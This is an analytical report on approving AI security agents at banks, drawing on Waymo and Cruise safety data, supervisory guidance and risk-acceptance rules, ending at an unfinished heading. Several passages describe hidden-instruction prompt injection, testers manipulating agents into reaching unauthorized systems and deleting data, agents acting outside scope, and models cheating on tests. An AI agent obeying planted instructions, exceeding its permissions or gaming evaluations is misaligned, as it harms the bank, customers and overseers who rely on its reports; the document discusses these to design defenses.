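Overall, Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower than human drivers'. For cyclists, three crashes are too few to tell whether Waymo is safer or more dangerous. None of the Waymo crashes was fatal, but human drivers would average only about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about a third of the time. In September 2026, Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* relayed the company's own newer figures, covering 271 million miles.

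### The dispute over the human benchmark

These results depend heavily on what counts as a crash. Federal rules made Waymo report even trivial contact, whereas human drivers fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the company reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. Had they kept all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in their sample, the rate would have been about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. That comparison would be unfair, but it shows how much the result depends on the researchers' reading of short and often partly redacted descriptions. Kusano and colleagues instead added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total.

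Other choices also affect the comparison. The human figures cover whole metropolitan areas, but Waymo served only parts of them. In San Francisco the comparison area included Oakland and other nearby places, and Waymo's advantage there was only 35 percent, against 76 percent in Phoenix. Nearly half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside, which lowers the number of injuries without making the driving any better. A human average that includes drunk and distracted drivers is also easier to beat than Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver. Teoh and colleagues warn that a crash rate below the human rate does not by itself make a service safe.

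These objections cast more doubt on the exact figure than on the conclusion. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that studies of insurance claims, which don't depend on what people report to the police, have also found substantial reductions. Only a very large benchmark error would erase a difference of two thirds. But the finding applies only to Waymo's cars in the areas and years studied, so a regulator can learn little from it about another company's cars.

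### How Cruise lost its permits

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. According to the DMV, the company showed them video that ended with the first stop, and it did not mention the dragging. The department later learned about the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Lawyers hired by the company later concluded that staff had tried to play it in full, but that connection problems had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly, and that nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly on the grounds that the cars were not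 safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The Public Utilities Commission also suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers.

Cruise's reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty and later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

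The DMV could not judge whether the car's behavior was an acceptable failure until it knew that the car had moved again. Crash statistics also depend on what operators disclose. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes serious enough to report, but could not calculate a rate because only Waymo published suitable mileage. Similarly, a bank supervisor who received a summary of an AI agent's incidents, without the original logs and the total number of runs, could not judge whether the failures were acceptable or calculate how often they occurred.

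### What a bank has, and what it lacks

The eye test and the robotaxi each had a narrow use, a countable outcome and a human baseline. For the eye test, the baseline was the graders' diagnosis and the screening that patients would otherwise get.

A bank can restrict a model to a narrow use, such as an agent that searches an isolated copy of the bank's payment software for flaws, with a fixed set of tools and no permission to change anything. The underlying model can still do far more, just as a medical chatbot meant to provide information can start offering treatment. The bank would therefore have to enforce the limits through the surrounding system, and the approval would cover only the model's use within those limits.

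A bank can count only some of the outcomes that a trial of an agent would need to measure. It can count outages. If the logs are complete and protected from the agent, it can also count the runs in which the agent acts outside its given scope, which gives the unauthorized action rate. Data thefts are harder to count because a bank may not notice them for months. Flaws the agent misses are harder still, because nobody knows how many flaws a large payment system contains, whereas graders in the eye trial could establish who had the disease. The bank could plant known flaws and count how many the agent finds, but these might be easier to find than the ones its own programmers left by accident.

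Banking mostly lacks a human baseline. Banks hire penetration testers, people who break into systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. But there is no public record, comparable to police data on crashes, of how often these testers exceed their instructions or interrupt a live service. A group of banks could start keeping one, but they would need to count human and AI incidents by the same rule to avoid repeating the dispute over minor scrapes.

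Even with all three in place, an adversary could make the measured rates misleading. Patients do not try to fool the software that examines their retinas, and most road users try to avoid a collision. In 2023, protesters trying to stop driverless cars in San Francisco found that they could immobilize one by placing a traffic cone on its hood. Years of ordinary driving would hardly have revealed how often that works.

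Suppose a bank runs its agent on 10,000 ordinary files, and wording in one of them sends the agent outside its scope. The measured failure rate is one in 10,000. An attacker who discovers the wording can put it into every file the agent is likely to read, and can use it against every bank with the same agent on the same day.

This also limits how far a bank could copy the approach the FDA is considering, which accepts more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterward. Monitoring works best when early failures are small and separate, so that the operator can stop after the first few, as Waymo did with its freeway service. But an attacker who finds a weakness in a bank's agent has a strong incentive to keep it secret until they can do the most damage.

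## Deciding what is approved: the model, the bank's system or the use

The FDA authorized the IDx-DR eye test for one group of patients and one camera, and a robotaxi's operational design domain limits where it may drive. A bank that approves a flaw-finding agent needs a similar limit. It could approve the model, the system it builds around the model, or the job it gives that system. That choice determines which harms the approval can cover.

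### One model in two jobs

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Suppose a bank runs the same weights in two services. One drafts emails, which an employee reads before sending. The other holds production credentials, meaning passwords that let it change the live payment system. If the model misunderstands an instruction, the email service produces a bad draft, but the other service might stop payments for a day. Someone who examined only the weights could not tell which of these harms to expect or how likely it was.

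American bank supervisors already reason this way about the statistical models banks use for lending and trading. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), similar models may present different risks at different banks, and even a sound model that produces accurate results carries high risk if a bank misapplies it.

An approval has to describe the access that comes with the job as well as the job itself, which means describing the bank's system. The FSB's June 2026 consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, separates how important a use is to the bank from how much harm it could do. An agent with a minor task may still have access to sensitive data, and could do serious damage if it goes beyond that task. The job description alone would not distinguish the harmless email service above from one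 that can read every employee's mailbox and send messages without review.

### What the bank cannot control

The main objection to approving uses is that some hazards exist whatever any one bank does. If a thief copies the weights of a model capable of cyberattacks, or its developer publishes them, other people can run it without the developer's filters and monitoring and use it to attack any bank. The risk in such a case depends on how capable the model is and how well the developer guards it.

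Examining the model itself would also keep banks from duplicating each other's tests. If a model tends to probe machines outside its scope, it may do so at every bank that uses it. A developer or a government institute could test for this tendency once and share the result. Each bank would still have to test its own setup, because its tools and prompts would differ from the tester's. In aviation, the FAA similarly certifies an engine type separately, but the aircraft's manufacturer must still show that the whole aircraft meets the rules with that engine installed.

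A bank also cannot approve its system without considering which model it uses. For example, a test network that safely contained last year's model might fail to contain one that can find a flaw in the network's own software.

Much of the disagreement goes away once decisions about the model (whether to release it, and to whom) are separated from decisions about its use (whether a bank may give it a particular job). A rough way to sort the hazards is to ask whether each would remain if the bank switched its agent off. Approving the agent's use cannot remove a hazard that would remain.

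### Five hazards for a bank

| Hazard | If the bank switched its agent off | What approval of its use can cover |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a cyber-capable model against the bank | Remains | Almost nothing |
| The bank's own agent acts outside its scope | Disappears | Most of it |
| Staff rely on wrong output | Disappears, apart from decisions already made | Most of it, for the uses the bank knows about |
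| The agent finds more flaws than staff can repair | The flaws remain | The pace of the search and the security of the findings |
| Many banks depend on one supplier | Remains for the other banks | This bank's fallback plan |

The FSB's draft mentions that attackers can use such models to find and exploit flaws by analyzing source code, testing web applications or examining compiled programs. Generative models also help criminals impersonate executives who can authorize large payments, or get past identity checks for new customers. A bank can prepare for these attacks as part of its general defenses, but this has little to do with whether its own agent is safe.

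An outside attacker can also work through the bank's agent, for example by hiding instructions in a file that the agent will read. That hazard does fall within an approval, because it exists only while the agent is running. The FSB's October guidance includes a case study at a large life insurer in which testers manipulated AI agents into trying to reach unauthorized systems, and one agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). One case study can't establish how common the problem is.

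Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. The FSB notes that an agent may take hundreds of intermediate steps toward a goal and make an error in any of them. Suppose each step has a one in 10,000 chance of taking the agent outside its scope, and the steps are independent. Over 300 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is about 3 percent. An approval that describes only the agent's goal and final report would not cover the intermediate steps.

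Wrong output does harm when someone acts on it. A flaw-finding agent might report that a piece of code is clean, leading the bank to cancel a human test that would have found the flaw. It might also suggest a repair that breaks the payment system. The FSB warns that defective AI-written code can affect system availability and data integrity, and that people tend to trust automated results too readily. An approval can bar the agent from installing repairs and require some human testing, but it cannot address uses that the bank's risk managers haven't been told about. If the payments team starts showing the agent's reports to the board as proof that its software is secure, the bank is relying on the agent for something it never approved.

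If an agent confirms 60 serious flaws a week in a bank's systems and staff can repair 25, 420 will be unrepaired after twelve weeks. A criminal who stole the list of these flaws could use it to attack the bank, so an approval can require the bank to protect the list and to pause the search when the backlog gets too long. During a pause, however, an attacker with a similar model may find flaws that the bank has not looked for. It would usually be better to keep searching the most exposed systems and pause elsewhere.

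Bank-by-bank approval is worst at handling dependence on one supplier. The FSB describes AI supply as highly concentrated at several levels, including cloud computing, hardware and the models themselves. Suppose 30 banks use the same model and each plans to move to the same second supplier if it fails. Each plan may be sound by itself, but if the second supplier has room for only five new banks, most of the plans will fail. Two models from different developers may also run on the same company's cloud. A bank can check whether its own main and backup models share a cloud, but only a supervisor who sees all 30 plans could notice that they rely on the same spare capacity.

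### Writing down the approved configuration

An approved configuration is the model version, tools, permissions, safeguards and use that an approval covers. The FSB's draft suggests details that banks can record about each use, such as its purpose, its known limits and the person accountable for it. It also reports that some banks record extra details for agents, such as which tools an agent can access. The table below adapts these suggestions to an imaginary bank's flaw-finding agent.

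| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find security flaws in the payment software and report them to the security team |
| Prohibited uses | Installing repairs; testing live systems; testing suppliers' systems |
| Model | One exact version and its settings, with no automatic upgrades |
| Instructions | Version 12 of the standing prompt |
| Tools | Code reader, debugger and test runner; no web browser or email |
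| Permissions | Read a copy of the source code; write only to 20 test machines; hold no live passwords |
| Data | Source code and invented payment records; no customer data |
| Environment | A separate network whose only outside connection goes to the model's supplier |
| Safeguards | Supplier's filters at a stated setting; a four-hour limit on each run; logs the agent cannot alter |
| Human approval | A security engineer approves each attempt to use a flaw the agent has found |
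| Findings | Encrypted storage; search pauses when 40 serious flaws await repair |
| Known limits | Nobody has tested the agent on the bank's mainframe code |
| Dependencies | The model's supplier, its cloud provider and any other agents that receive the findings |
| Fallback | Human testers and conventional scanning tools |
| Accountable person | Head of payments technology |
| Evidence | Test reports for this configuration, with dates and unresolved problems |
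| End of approval | A fixed date, or any change to the entries above that the bank has not reviewed |

Each entry should be specific enough for someone else to check. "Limited access to test systems" could describe almost any arrangement, but an engineer can verify in a few minutes that an account can write to 20 named machines and no others.

The permissions entry should describe what the surrounding system enforces. A prompt instruction to leave the live system alone is not a permission setting, because the model may misread it and an attacker may find a way to override it. An agent with no live password and no network route to the live system would have to get around both barriers to reach it. Those barriers can also fail, even on a separate network, so the bank needs to test them with the approved model. The one outside connection in the example is an obvious place to start.

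The model entry is hard to enforce because the supplier usually runs the model on its own computers. The FSB warns that suppliers may change the model behind a service without adequate notice. Returning to an earlier version can be difficult or impossible. The bank therefore needs a contract that fixes the version for a stated period and allows time to test a replacement. It also needs to record the supplier's filters, since under Anthropic's new access tiers two banks could use the same model version with different safeguards.

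For generative AI and agents, the FSB suggests keeping earlier versions of prompts, recording model settings and logging the reasoning text that a model produces as it works. This text can help an investigator, but it may not reflect what led to an action. A separate record of commands and network traffic would show what the agent did.

The FSB reports that banks with reusable agents sometimes track each agent's permitted uses and known risks, and that the more advanced banks have a form of agent "certification". The bank reviews an agent, approves it within defined boundaries and records the permitted scope in its inventory. The approval is internal, and the FSB gives no failure rate that an agent must meet to get it.

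Reusing approved agents saves work, but approving each agent separately does not show that they are safe together. Suppose a bank has approved one agent to read source code and another to send reports to outside contractors. Each may be acceptable alone, but if the first can pass its findings to the second, together they can send details of unrepaired flaws out of the bank, a risk that neither approval covered. The dependencies entry should therefore name other agents, and connecting two of them should require a new review.

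### American guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, American bank supervisors replaced their main guidance on models, SR 11-7, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve issued the new version as SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it with Bulletin 2026-13.

SR 26-2 defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are, in the words of the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), "novel and rapidly evolving", but it still covers other kinds of AI. A flaw-finding agent might have fallen outside the definition anyway, since it mostly produces reports and actions, not estimates.

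For the models it covers, the guidance describes a validation process that starts from the intended use. If a model estimates how likely small businesses are to default on their loans, validators examine its design, including its assumptions and data, and compare its estimates with actual defaults. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 2 percent chance of default, about 20 should have defaulted, and a count of 45 would suggest that the bank should adjust or replace the model. The bank keeps checking after launch because customers and markets change.

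Validation normally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent need can start sooner, but it should then consider limiting the model's use or watching it more closely. The reviewers need expertise, independence from the developers and enough influence to get changes made. Banks should also validate models they buy, even though the seller may withhold the code or data. Before extending a model to a new purpose, a bank should consider further analysis of that purpose.

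Much of this would suit an agent that looks for flaws, especially the independent review and the attention to new purposes. Comparing the agent's results with outcomes would be harder, because flaws the agent misses, unlike loan defaults, may never be discovered.

The supervisors had a reasonable case for the exclusion, since a method designed for estimating defaults could give false comfort about an agent that takes actions. But the exclusion leaves banks with the least specific guidance on some of the tools they find hardest to understand. Banks are to choose suitable controls for these tools through their own risk management. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complained that bankers would have to resolve many of the concerns about agents themselves.

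SR 26-2 does not set up a process for approving models, even the ones it covers. It sets no enforceable standard, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

In April the agencies promised to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. On 12 June, the Daily Record (2026) still described the request as planned. Such a request imposes no rules and only gathers views before regulators decide whether to act, so even after the request is issued, a bank would have to wait to learn what its supervisor would accept.

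### The FSB's twelve practices

The FSB's guidance covers generative AI and agents, and it has banks assess each use separately. It contains 12 voluntary practices, four on governance across the organization and eight on managing AI from proposal to retirement.

Under the June draft, a bank first assesses how important a proposed use is and what harm it could do. It estimates the risk before safeguards and the residual risk after them, then chooses controls to match. The bank repeats the assessment at intervals and after events such as an incident or a decision to use the AI in critical operations. A board may also rule out some uses when it sets the bank's risk appetite.

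The final version, published on 15 October, is stricter about agents. Banks should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. For a flaw-finding agent, triggers could include any attempt to use a flaw it has found and a request for access to a new machine. The FSB also dropped its advice to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and now warns that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. That change is sensible because a bank should not count on an agent to infer limits that an experienced tester would, such as not shutting down the payment system on payday when told to "check" it.

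The FSB did not design the June draft for frontier-model risks, though it expected some of the practices to help with them. The final text, as quoted by PYMNTS, acknowledges that advanced models may greatly increase the speed and scale of cyber attacks. But the revisions that DIGIT and CNA describe concern agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Neither reports any new practice for deciding whether a frontier model is safe to release, and guidance addressed to banks would be unlikely to include one.

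The practices are voluntary, but they may still affect what supervisors expect. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), the law firm Skadden describes them as bringing together expectations emerging among major financial regulators, and advises firms to compare their own governance with them.

### Treasury's controls and rules outside the United States

The US Treasury's AI risk framework for financial firms is more detailed, with 230 control objectives, which are aims that a firm's safeguards should achieve. A list this long can help a bank notice a safeguard it has forgotten. But the number of objectives a bank meets does not measure its remaining risk, because a single badly chosen permission could matter more than many well-kept records.

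Canada's banking supervisor, OSFI, has a guideline on model risk, E-23, that takes effect in May 2027. It includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model and, unlike the American supervisors, OSFI does not exclude generative and agentic systems.

Some Asian authorities have concentrated on helping banks try the technology. The FSB's draft describes a Hong Kong scheme in which banks pilot generative AI with supervisory guidance, technical support and computing power. In March 2026, a group of financial and technology firms convened by Singapore's central bank published a toolkit for managing AI risk. A supervised pilot could be particularly useful for a flaw-finding agent, since the supervisor would see the actual tools and permissions before the bank relied on them.

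The European Union's AI Act regulates both uses and models. It classes AI that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, whichever model the lender chooses, but its list of high-risk uses does not include searching a bank's own software for flaws. The act puts separate duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

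## Setting the limit of acceptable risk

After a bank has written down what its approval covers, it must decide how much residual risk to accept. An acceptance criterion is a rule, fixed in advance, that sets this limit. Regulators use several kinds, and two banks with the same agent and the same evidence could reach opposite decisions by choosing different ones.

### Five rules for "safe enough"

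Suppose a bank fears that its flaw-finding agent will stop payments for a day, which would cost the bank and its customers $100 million. Let p be the chance that the agent does this in a given year, and q the same chance for the human testers it would replace. With invented limits, five common rules look like this:

| Rule | The bank may proceed if |
|---|---|
| Fixed limit | p is at most 1 in 1,000 |
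| ALARP | p is at most 1 in 100, and any further safeguard would cost more than 3 times the loss it prevents |
| No worse than what it replaces | p is no higher than q |
| Limited marginal risk | p minus q is at most 1 in 2,000 |
| Expected benefit above expected harm | The yearly benefit is more than p × $100 million |

A fixed limit pairs a likelihood with a severity, as aviation's targets do. ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") adds a duty to keep reducing a risk already under the limit. Ziosi and colleagues note that European transport regulation formalises the rule against doing worse than the old system as GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". A limit on marginal risk allows a deployment to add a small amount of risk to a stated baseline. To compare expected benefit with expected harm, an analyst multiplies each possible gain and loss by its probability, then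 totals the gains and losses separately.

For each agent in the next table, one rule gives the opposite answer to the other four.

| Agent | p | q | Safeguard still available | Yearly benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 500 | 1 in 400 | None | $1 million | Fails only the fixed limit |
| B | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 | One that costs $10,000 a year and halves p | $1 million | Fails only ALARP |
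| C | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 4,000 | None | $1 million | Fails only "no worse" |
| D | 1 in 400 | 1 in 450 | One that costs $10,000 a year and halves p | $200,000 | Passes only marginal risk |
| E | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 1,000 | None | $30,000 | Fails only expected benefit |

Agent A is safer than the testers and brings in $1 million a year against an expected harm of $200,000, but neither fact counts under a fixed limit. Agent B's missing safeguard would prevent $25,000 of expected loss a year for $10,000, so under ALARP the bank has to add it even though the risk is already low. Agent C is twice as likely as the testers to stop payments, though both chances are small. Agent D does more harm than good and lacks a cheap safeguard, and it passes the marginal test only because the testers were nearly as bad. Agent E is fairly safe but finds too few flaws to be worth running.

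### ALARP in British practice

In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, published its framework for tolerable risk, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Under this framework, a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between those figures, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, provided that whoever creates it keeps it as low as reasonably practicable.

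The upper limit protects people who bear a risk from which someone else profits. Weighing costs against benefits would not protect them on its own because, as HSE points out, it sets no maximum level of risk. An agent with a 1 in 50 chance each year of stopping payments would pass such a test if it brought the bank just over $2 million, even if customers bore most of the loss.

The upper limit for workers is lenient. According to the consultancy Risktec, HSE chose 1 in 1,000 because it was close to the risk in mining, quarrying, demolition and deep-sea fishing. HSE admits that its upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate in British construction was about 1 in 21,000, so the duty to keep reducing risk mattered more than the upper limit.

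That duty comes from a 1949 court case about a coal mine, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. The owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave out a safeguard only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* turns this into a calculation that divides the safeguard's cost by its benefit and compares the result with a "disproportion factor". HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for major chemical sites and since withdrawn, set the factor at 1 or more, rising as the risk approaches the ceiling. It mentioned 10 as a possible maximum.

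If agent B's safeguard cost $50,000 a year instead of $10,000, the ratio would be 2. The bank could skip the safeguard under a factor of 1, but not under the factor of 3 in the example. A factor of 1 might be enough if the bank bore the whole loss, but a higher one makes sense when customers share the loss, because they did not choose the risk.

HSE's figures concern deaths, so a bank cannot simply copy them, but it can copy the two questions in HSE's guidance for chemical sites: what more could the operator do to reduce the risk, and why has it not done so? A bank does not need to know p to ask why its agent needs an outside connection, which is a great advantage when nobody can estimate p well. HSE also expects operators to follow established good practice whatever their risk estimates, but there is little established practice for AI agents. Critics have long complained that ALARP is vague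 and can stifle innovation.

### A choice of values

Test results cannot determine which of the five rules a bank should use. In *Acceptable Risk* (1981), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues argued that people accept options, each with its own benefits, costs and risks, rather than risks as such. A risk that is acceptable in one choice may therefore be unacceptable when a better alternative exists. Engineers can estimate how often an agent will stop payments, but they have no special authority on how to weigh a day without wages against faster repair of security flaws.

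Existing limits on acceptable risk can differ by a factor of 100,000, which engineering differences between the regulated activities can hardly explain. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, an accident that kills 1,000 people is unacceptable if its probability is more than 1 in 10,000 a year. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, the threshold for such an accident is 1 in a billion a year. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes both figures from a survey of many industries.

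Politics has openly shaped British limits on risk. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. That figure comes from a group of installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Ministers judged the risk there just tolerable after improvements and a debate in Parliament. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure activities for the young, even though the historical risk of death was low. A bank's failure to process wage payments could cause a similar reaction, out of proportion to the money lost.

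### A tiny chance of unlimited harm

Some harms from frontier AI have no obvious upper limit, which appears to defeat any rule for accepting risk. However strict the limit on likelihood, even one in a billion, someone can imagine a loss so large that the expected harm (likelihood multiplied by loss) exceeds any benefit.

A defender of ALARP can reply that a regulator can work from credible scenarios instead of the worst outcome anyone can imagine. Under HSE's approach, analysts build these scenarios, make them more pessimistic where they know less, and ask what would make each less likely. Rejecting the agent also carries some chance of extreme harm, because the bank may leave a flaw that an attacker uses to start a wider banking crisis. If any chance of unlimited harm were enough to rule out an option, the bank could neither use the agent nor refuse it.

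The reply only partly succeeds. If the possible loss is unlimited, the ALARP calculation justifies every safeguard that reduces its likelihood, at any cost. HSE accepts that society finds some consequences too extreme to risk "however small the likelihood", and it considers a ban where nobody can be confident that controls will work. It reports few such bans. One, from 1967, covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen to which exposure is very difficult to control.

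ALARP therefore works when someone can describe a credible worst case. A bank can do that reasonably well for an agent confined to 20 test machines: the agent escapes, payments stop, attackers get the list of flaws, and the bank itself might fail. It is much harder to bound the worst case of publishing the weights of a model with strong cyber capabilities, and nobody could withdraw the weights later. A regulator who applied HSE's reasoning might well refuse to allow publication.

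### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Limits on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists, suit decisions about whether to release it. If criminals can already break into banks with existing tools, withholding a model that adds nothing to their abilities protects nobody. Koessler and colleagues generally prefer such limits for harms that AI makes worse, such as cyber attacks, and want developers to state the increase in absolute terms. Doubling a one-in-a-million chance adds far less risk than raising a 10 percent chance to 11 percent.

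If the limit applies only to the risk a new model adds to that from existing models, the total risk can keep rising even though every model passes. Suppose a bank has a 10 percent chance of suffering a major attack each year, and each new model may add at most 1 percentage point. If ten models come out in turn and each adds 0.9 points, all ten pass, but the yearly chance of an attack rises to 19 percent. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work that calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They also find that developers use different baselines, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models.

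Koessler and colleagues also warn that if each developer adds its rivals' expected releases to the baseline, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the published safety policies of 12 developers and found that several already measure risk relative to competitors.

A regulator could stop the drift by fixing the baseline at a date and limiting the total increase. If the limit were 3 points above the level before Mythos Preview, the fourth model in the example would fail, because four increases of 0.9 come to 3.6. This would be hard on the fourth developer, whose model is no worse than the three that passed. The estimate would also become less reliable every year, since someone would have to work out how dangerous the world would have been without the later models,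 while attackers and defenders both kept changing. Even so, a rough estimate against a fixed date would reveal a gradual rise that comparisons with the latest model would miss, however precise they were.

Banks can cause the same drift themselves. If a bank compares each version of its agent only with the previous one, a series of small increases in risk can make the agent much riskier than the human testers the agent originally replaced.

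### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold sets the acceptable likelihood and severity of harm. It might limit how much a model can raise the chance that criminals steal $1 billion from banks in a year. A capability threshold is a level of model ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help, that triggers required safeguards. Koessler and colleagues set out this distinction in 2024 and argued that capability is an imperfect stand-in for risk. Harm also depends on how many attackers want to use the model, whether they can get it and how well their targets defend themselves.

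Developers mostly use capability thresholds, largely because capabilities are easier to test than risk is to estimate. Estimating risk requires data on incidents, which are few, and judgments about rare disasters, which are unreliable. The necessary information is also split between developers, who know how people use their models, and governments, whose intelligence agencies know more about attackers.

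A company that has already built a model has strong reasons to decide that the model's risk is acceptable. A risk threshold set beforehand makes that harder, but the company could instead produce a lower estimate of the risk, so a regulator would have to check the estimates too.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. Suppose a regulator will accept at most one extra major bank theft every ten years as a result of a model's release, and expects 50 criminal groups to try using the model each year. If each group makes one attempt a year, the model can raise the chance of success per attempt by at most 0.2 percentage points, since 50 × 0.002 is 0.1 thefts a year. Experts then judge what test performance would correspond to that increase, and the developer has to add safeguards before its model reaches that level. If there are really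 500 groups, the same capability threshold allows one extra theft a year, ten times the intended limit, and no test of the model would reveal the mistake.

Current policies seldom include the first step, which is defining how much risk the developer would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 developers below 25 percent on this step and found that many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The scores are based on published documents, so a company might have a stricter limit in private, but a bank choosing a supplier could not use it.

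### What the EU code asks for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, gives developers of the most capable models a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign it must set acceptance criteria for the large-scale risks it covers and include a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin must allow for a model becoming more capable after its assessment, tests that fail to bring out its full ability, and safeguards that people get around or switch off. If the risk is still unacceptable with safeguards in place, the developer must add more safeguards, halt deployment or recall the model.

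In the theft example, experts who thought their tests might miss half of a model's effect would set the threshold at a measured rise of 0.1 points instead of 0.2. A bank could likewise treat the upper end of its estimate of p for its own agent as the true figure. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' policies often leave out such safety margins.

The code lets developers set the level of acceptable risk and express their risk estimates in several ways, from a probability distribution to a single word such as "moderate". A developer could therefore follow the code without giving a bank a figure to compare with its own limit.

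### Limits that banks already use

Banks have some experience with numerical limits on rare losses. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, bases its main formula for credit risk on a 99.9 percent confidence level over one year. In theory, a bank's losses should exceed the capital the formula requires only once in 1,000 years. The committee once applied the same level to banks' own models of operational risks such as cyber attacks. In 2017 it agreed to replace those models with a standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses, partly because results from different banks were hard to compare.

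Supervisors already accept the once-in-1,000-years figure, so it could serve as a precedent for an AI limit. But it describes a loss large enough to threaten the whole bank, so a single agent should account for only a small share of that risk. If a bank ran 100 agents, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing such a loss in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 9.5 percent. To keep the total near 1 in 1,000, the bank would have to limit each agent to about 1 in 100,000, much as aviation divides its accident target among possible failures. Capital also mainly protects the bank's solvency and does not help a customer who misses a rent payment because of an outage.

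British rules on operational resilience come closer to that customer's problem. Banks must set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption they could tolerate, usually with a time limit. A bank might decide that it must restore payments within 24 hours. Since March 2025, banks have had to be able to stay within their tolerances in severe but plausible disruptions. A limit on AI risk could use these tolerances to measure severity, but they do not provide a likelihood, because the rules require banks to assume that the disruption has happened. Impact tolerances also suit outages better than data theft, which a bank cannot undo by restarting a system.

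The board's risk appetite sits above these and states how much risk of each kind the bank is willing to take. It identifies who has the authority to choose a limit and makes them answerable for it. But boards often express it in phrases such as "low appetite for cyber risk", which are too vague for any agent to clearly fail.

A bank could combine the three into a criterion that an agent can fail. Its board might rule that the agent's chance of stopping payments for longer than the impact tolerance must be at most 1 in 100,000 a year, counting uncertainty against the agent. It might also require staff to add any safeguard that costs less than three times the loss it prevents. If the limit proved too loose, the bank's shareholders would bear only part of the harm, because a long stoppage could spread to other banks and their customers. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most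 legitimate people to set risk thresholds. For stoppages that could spread between banks, a supervisor should at least have to approve the bank's limit.

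## Choosing the metric: what each candidate measures

A bank's board can require the yearly chance of its flaw-finding agent stopping payments to stay below 1 in 100,000, but no test of a model measures that probability. Testers have to use a proxy that is easier to measure and argue that it tracks the risk. A good proxy would rise and fall with harm to the bank, respond when the bank adds a safeguard, and allow a pass mark. It would also be hard to game and slow to saturate, which happens when the best models all get top scores and the test can no longer distinguish them.

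| Metric | Tracks harm to the bank | Responds to safeguards | Pass mark | How someone could game it | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score: what a model can do in a test | Loosely | No, if testers switch them off | Easy to set, hard to justify | Train on similar tasks; the model may cheat | Within months |
| Uplift: how much better people do with the model | Better, for outside attackers | Yes, if testers leave them on | Possible | Choose participants or tasks that hide the effect | Slow, but each result ages with its model |
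| Safeguard strength: effort or cost to defeat protections | Only for misuse | Yes | Possible, in hours or money | Fix only the known bypasses | Not yet |
| Unauthorized action rate: share of runs outside the given scope | Well, for the bank's own agent | Partly | Yes | Define the scope loosely; add easy runs | When every model scores zero |
| Expected loss per year | Directly | Yes | Yes | Choose favorable assumptions | Never |

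### The 32-step attack

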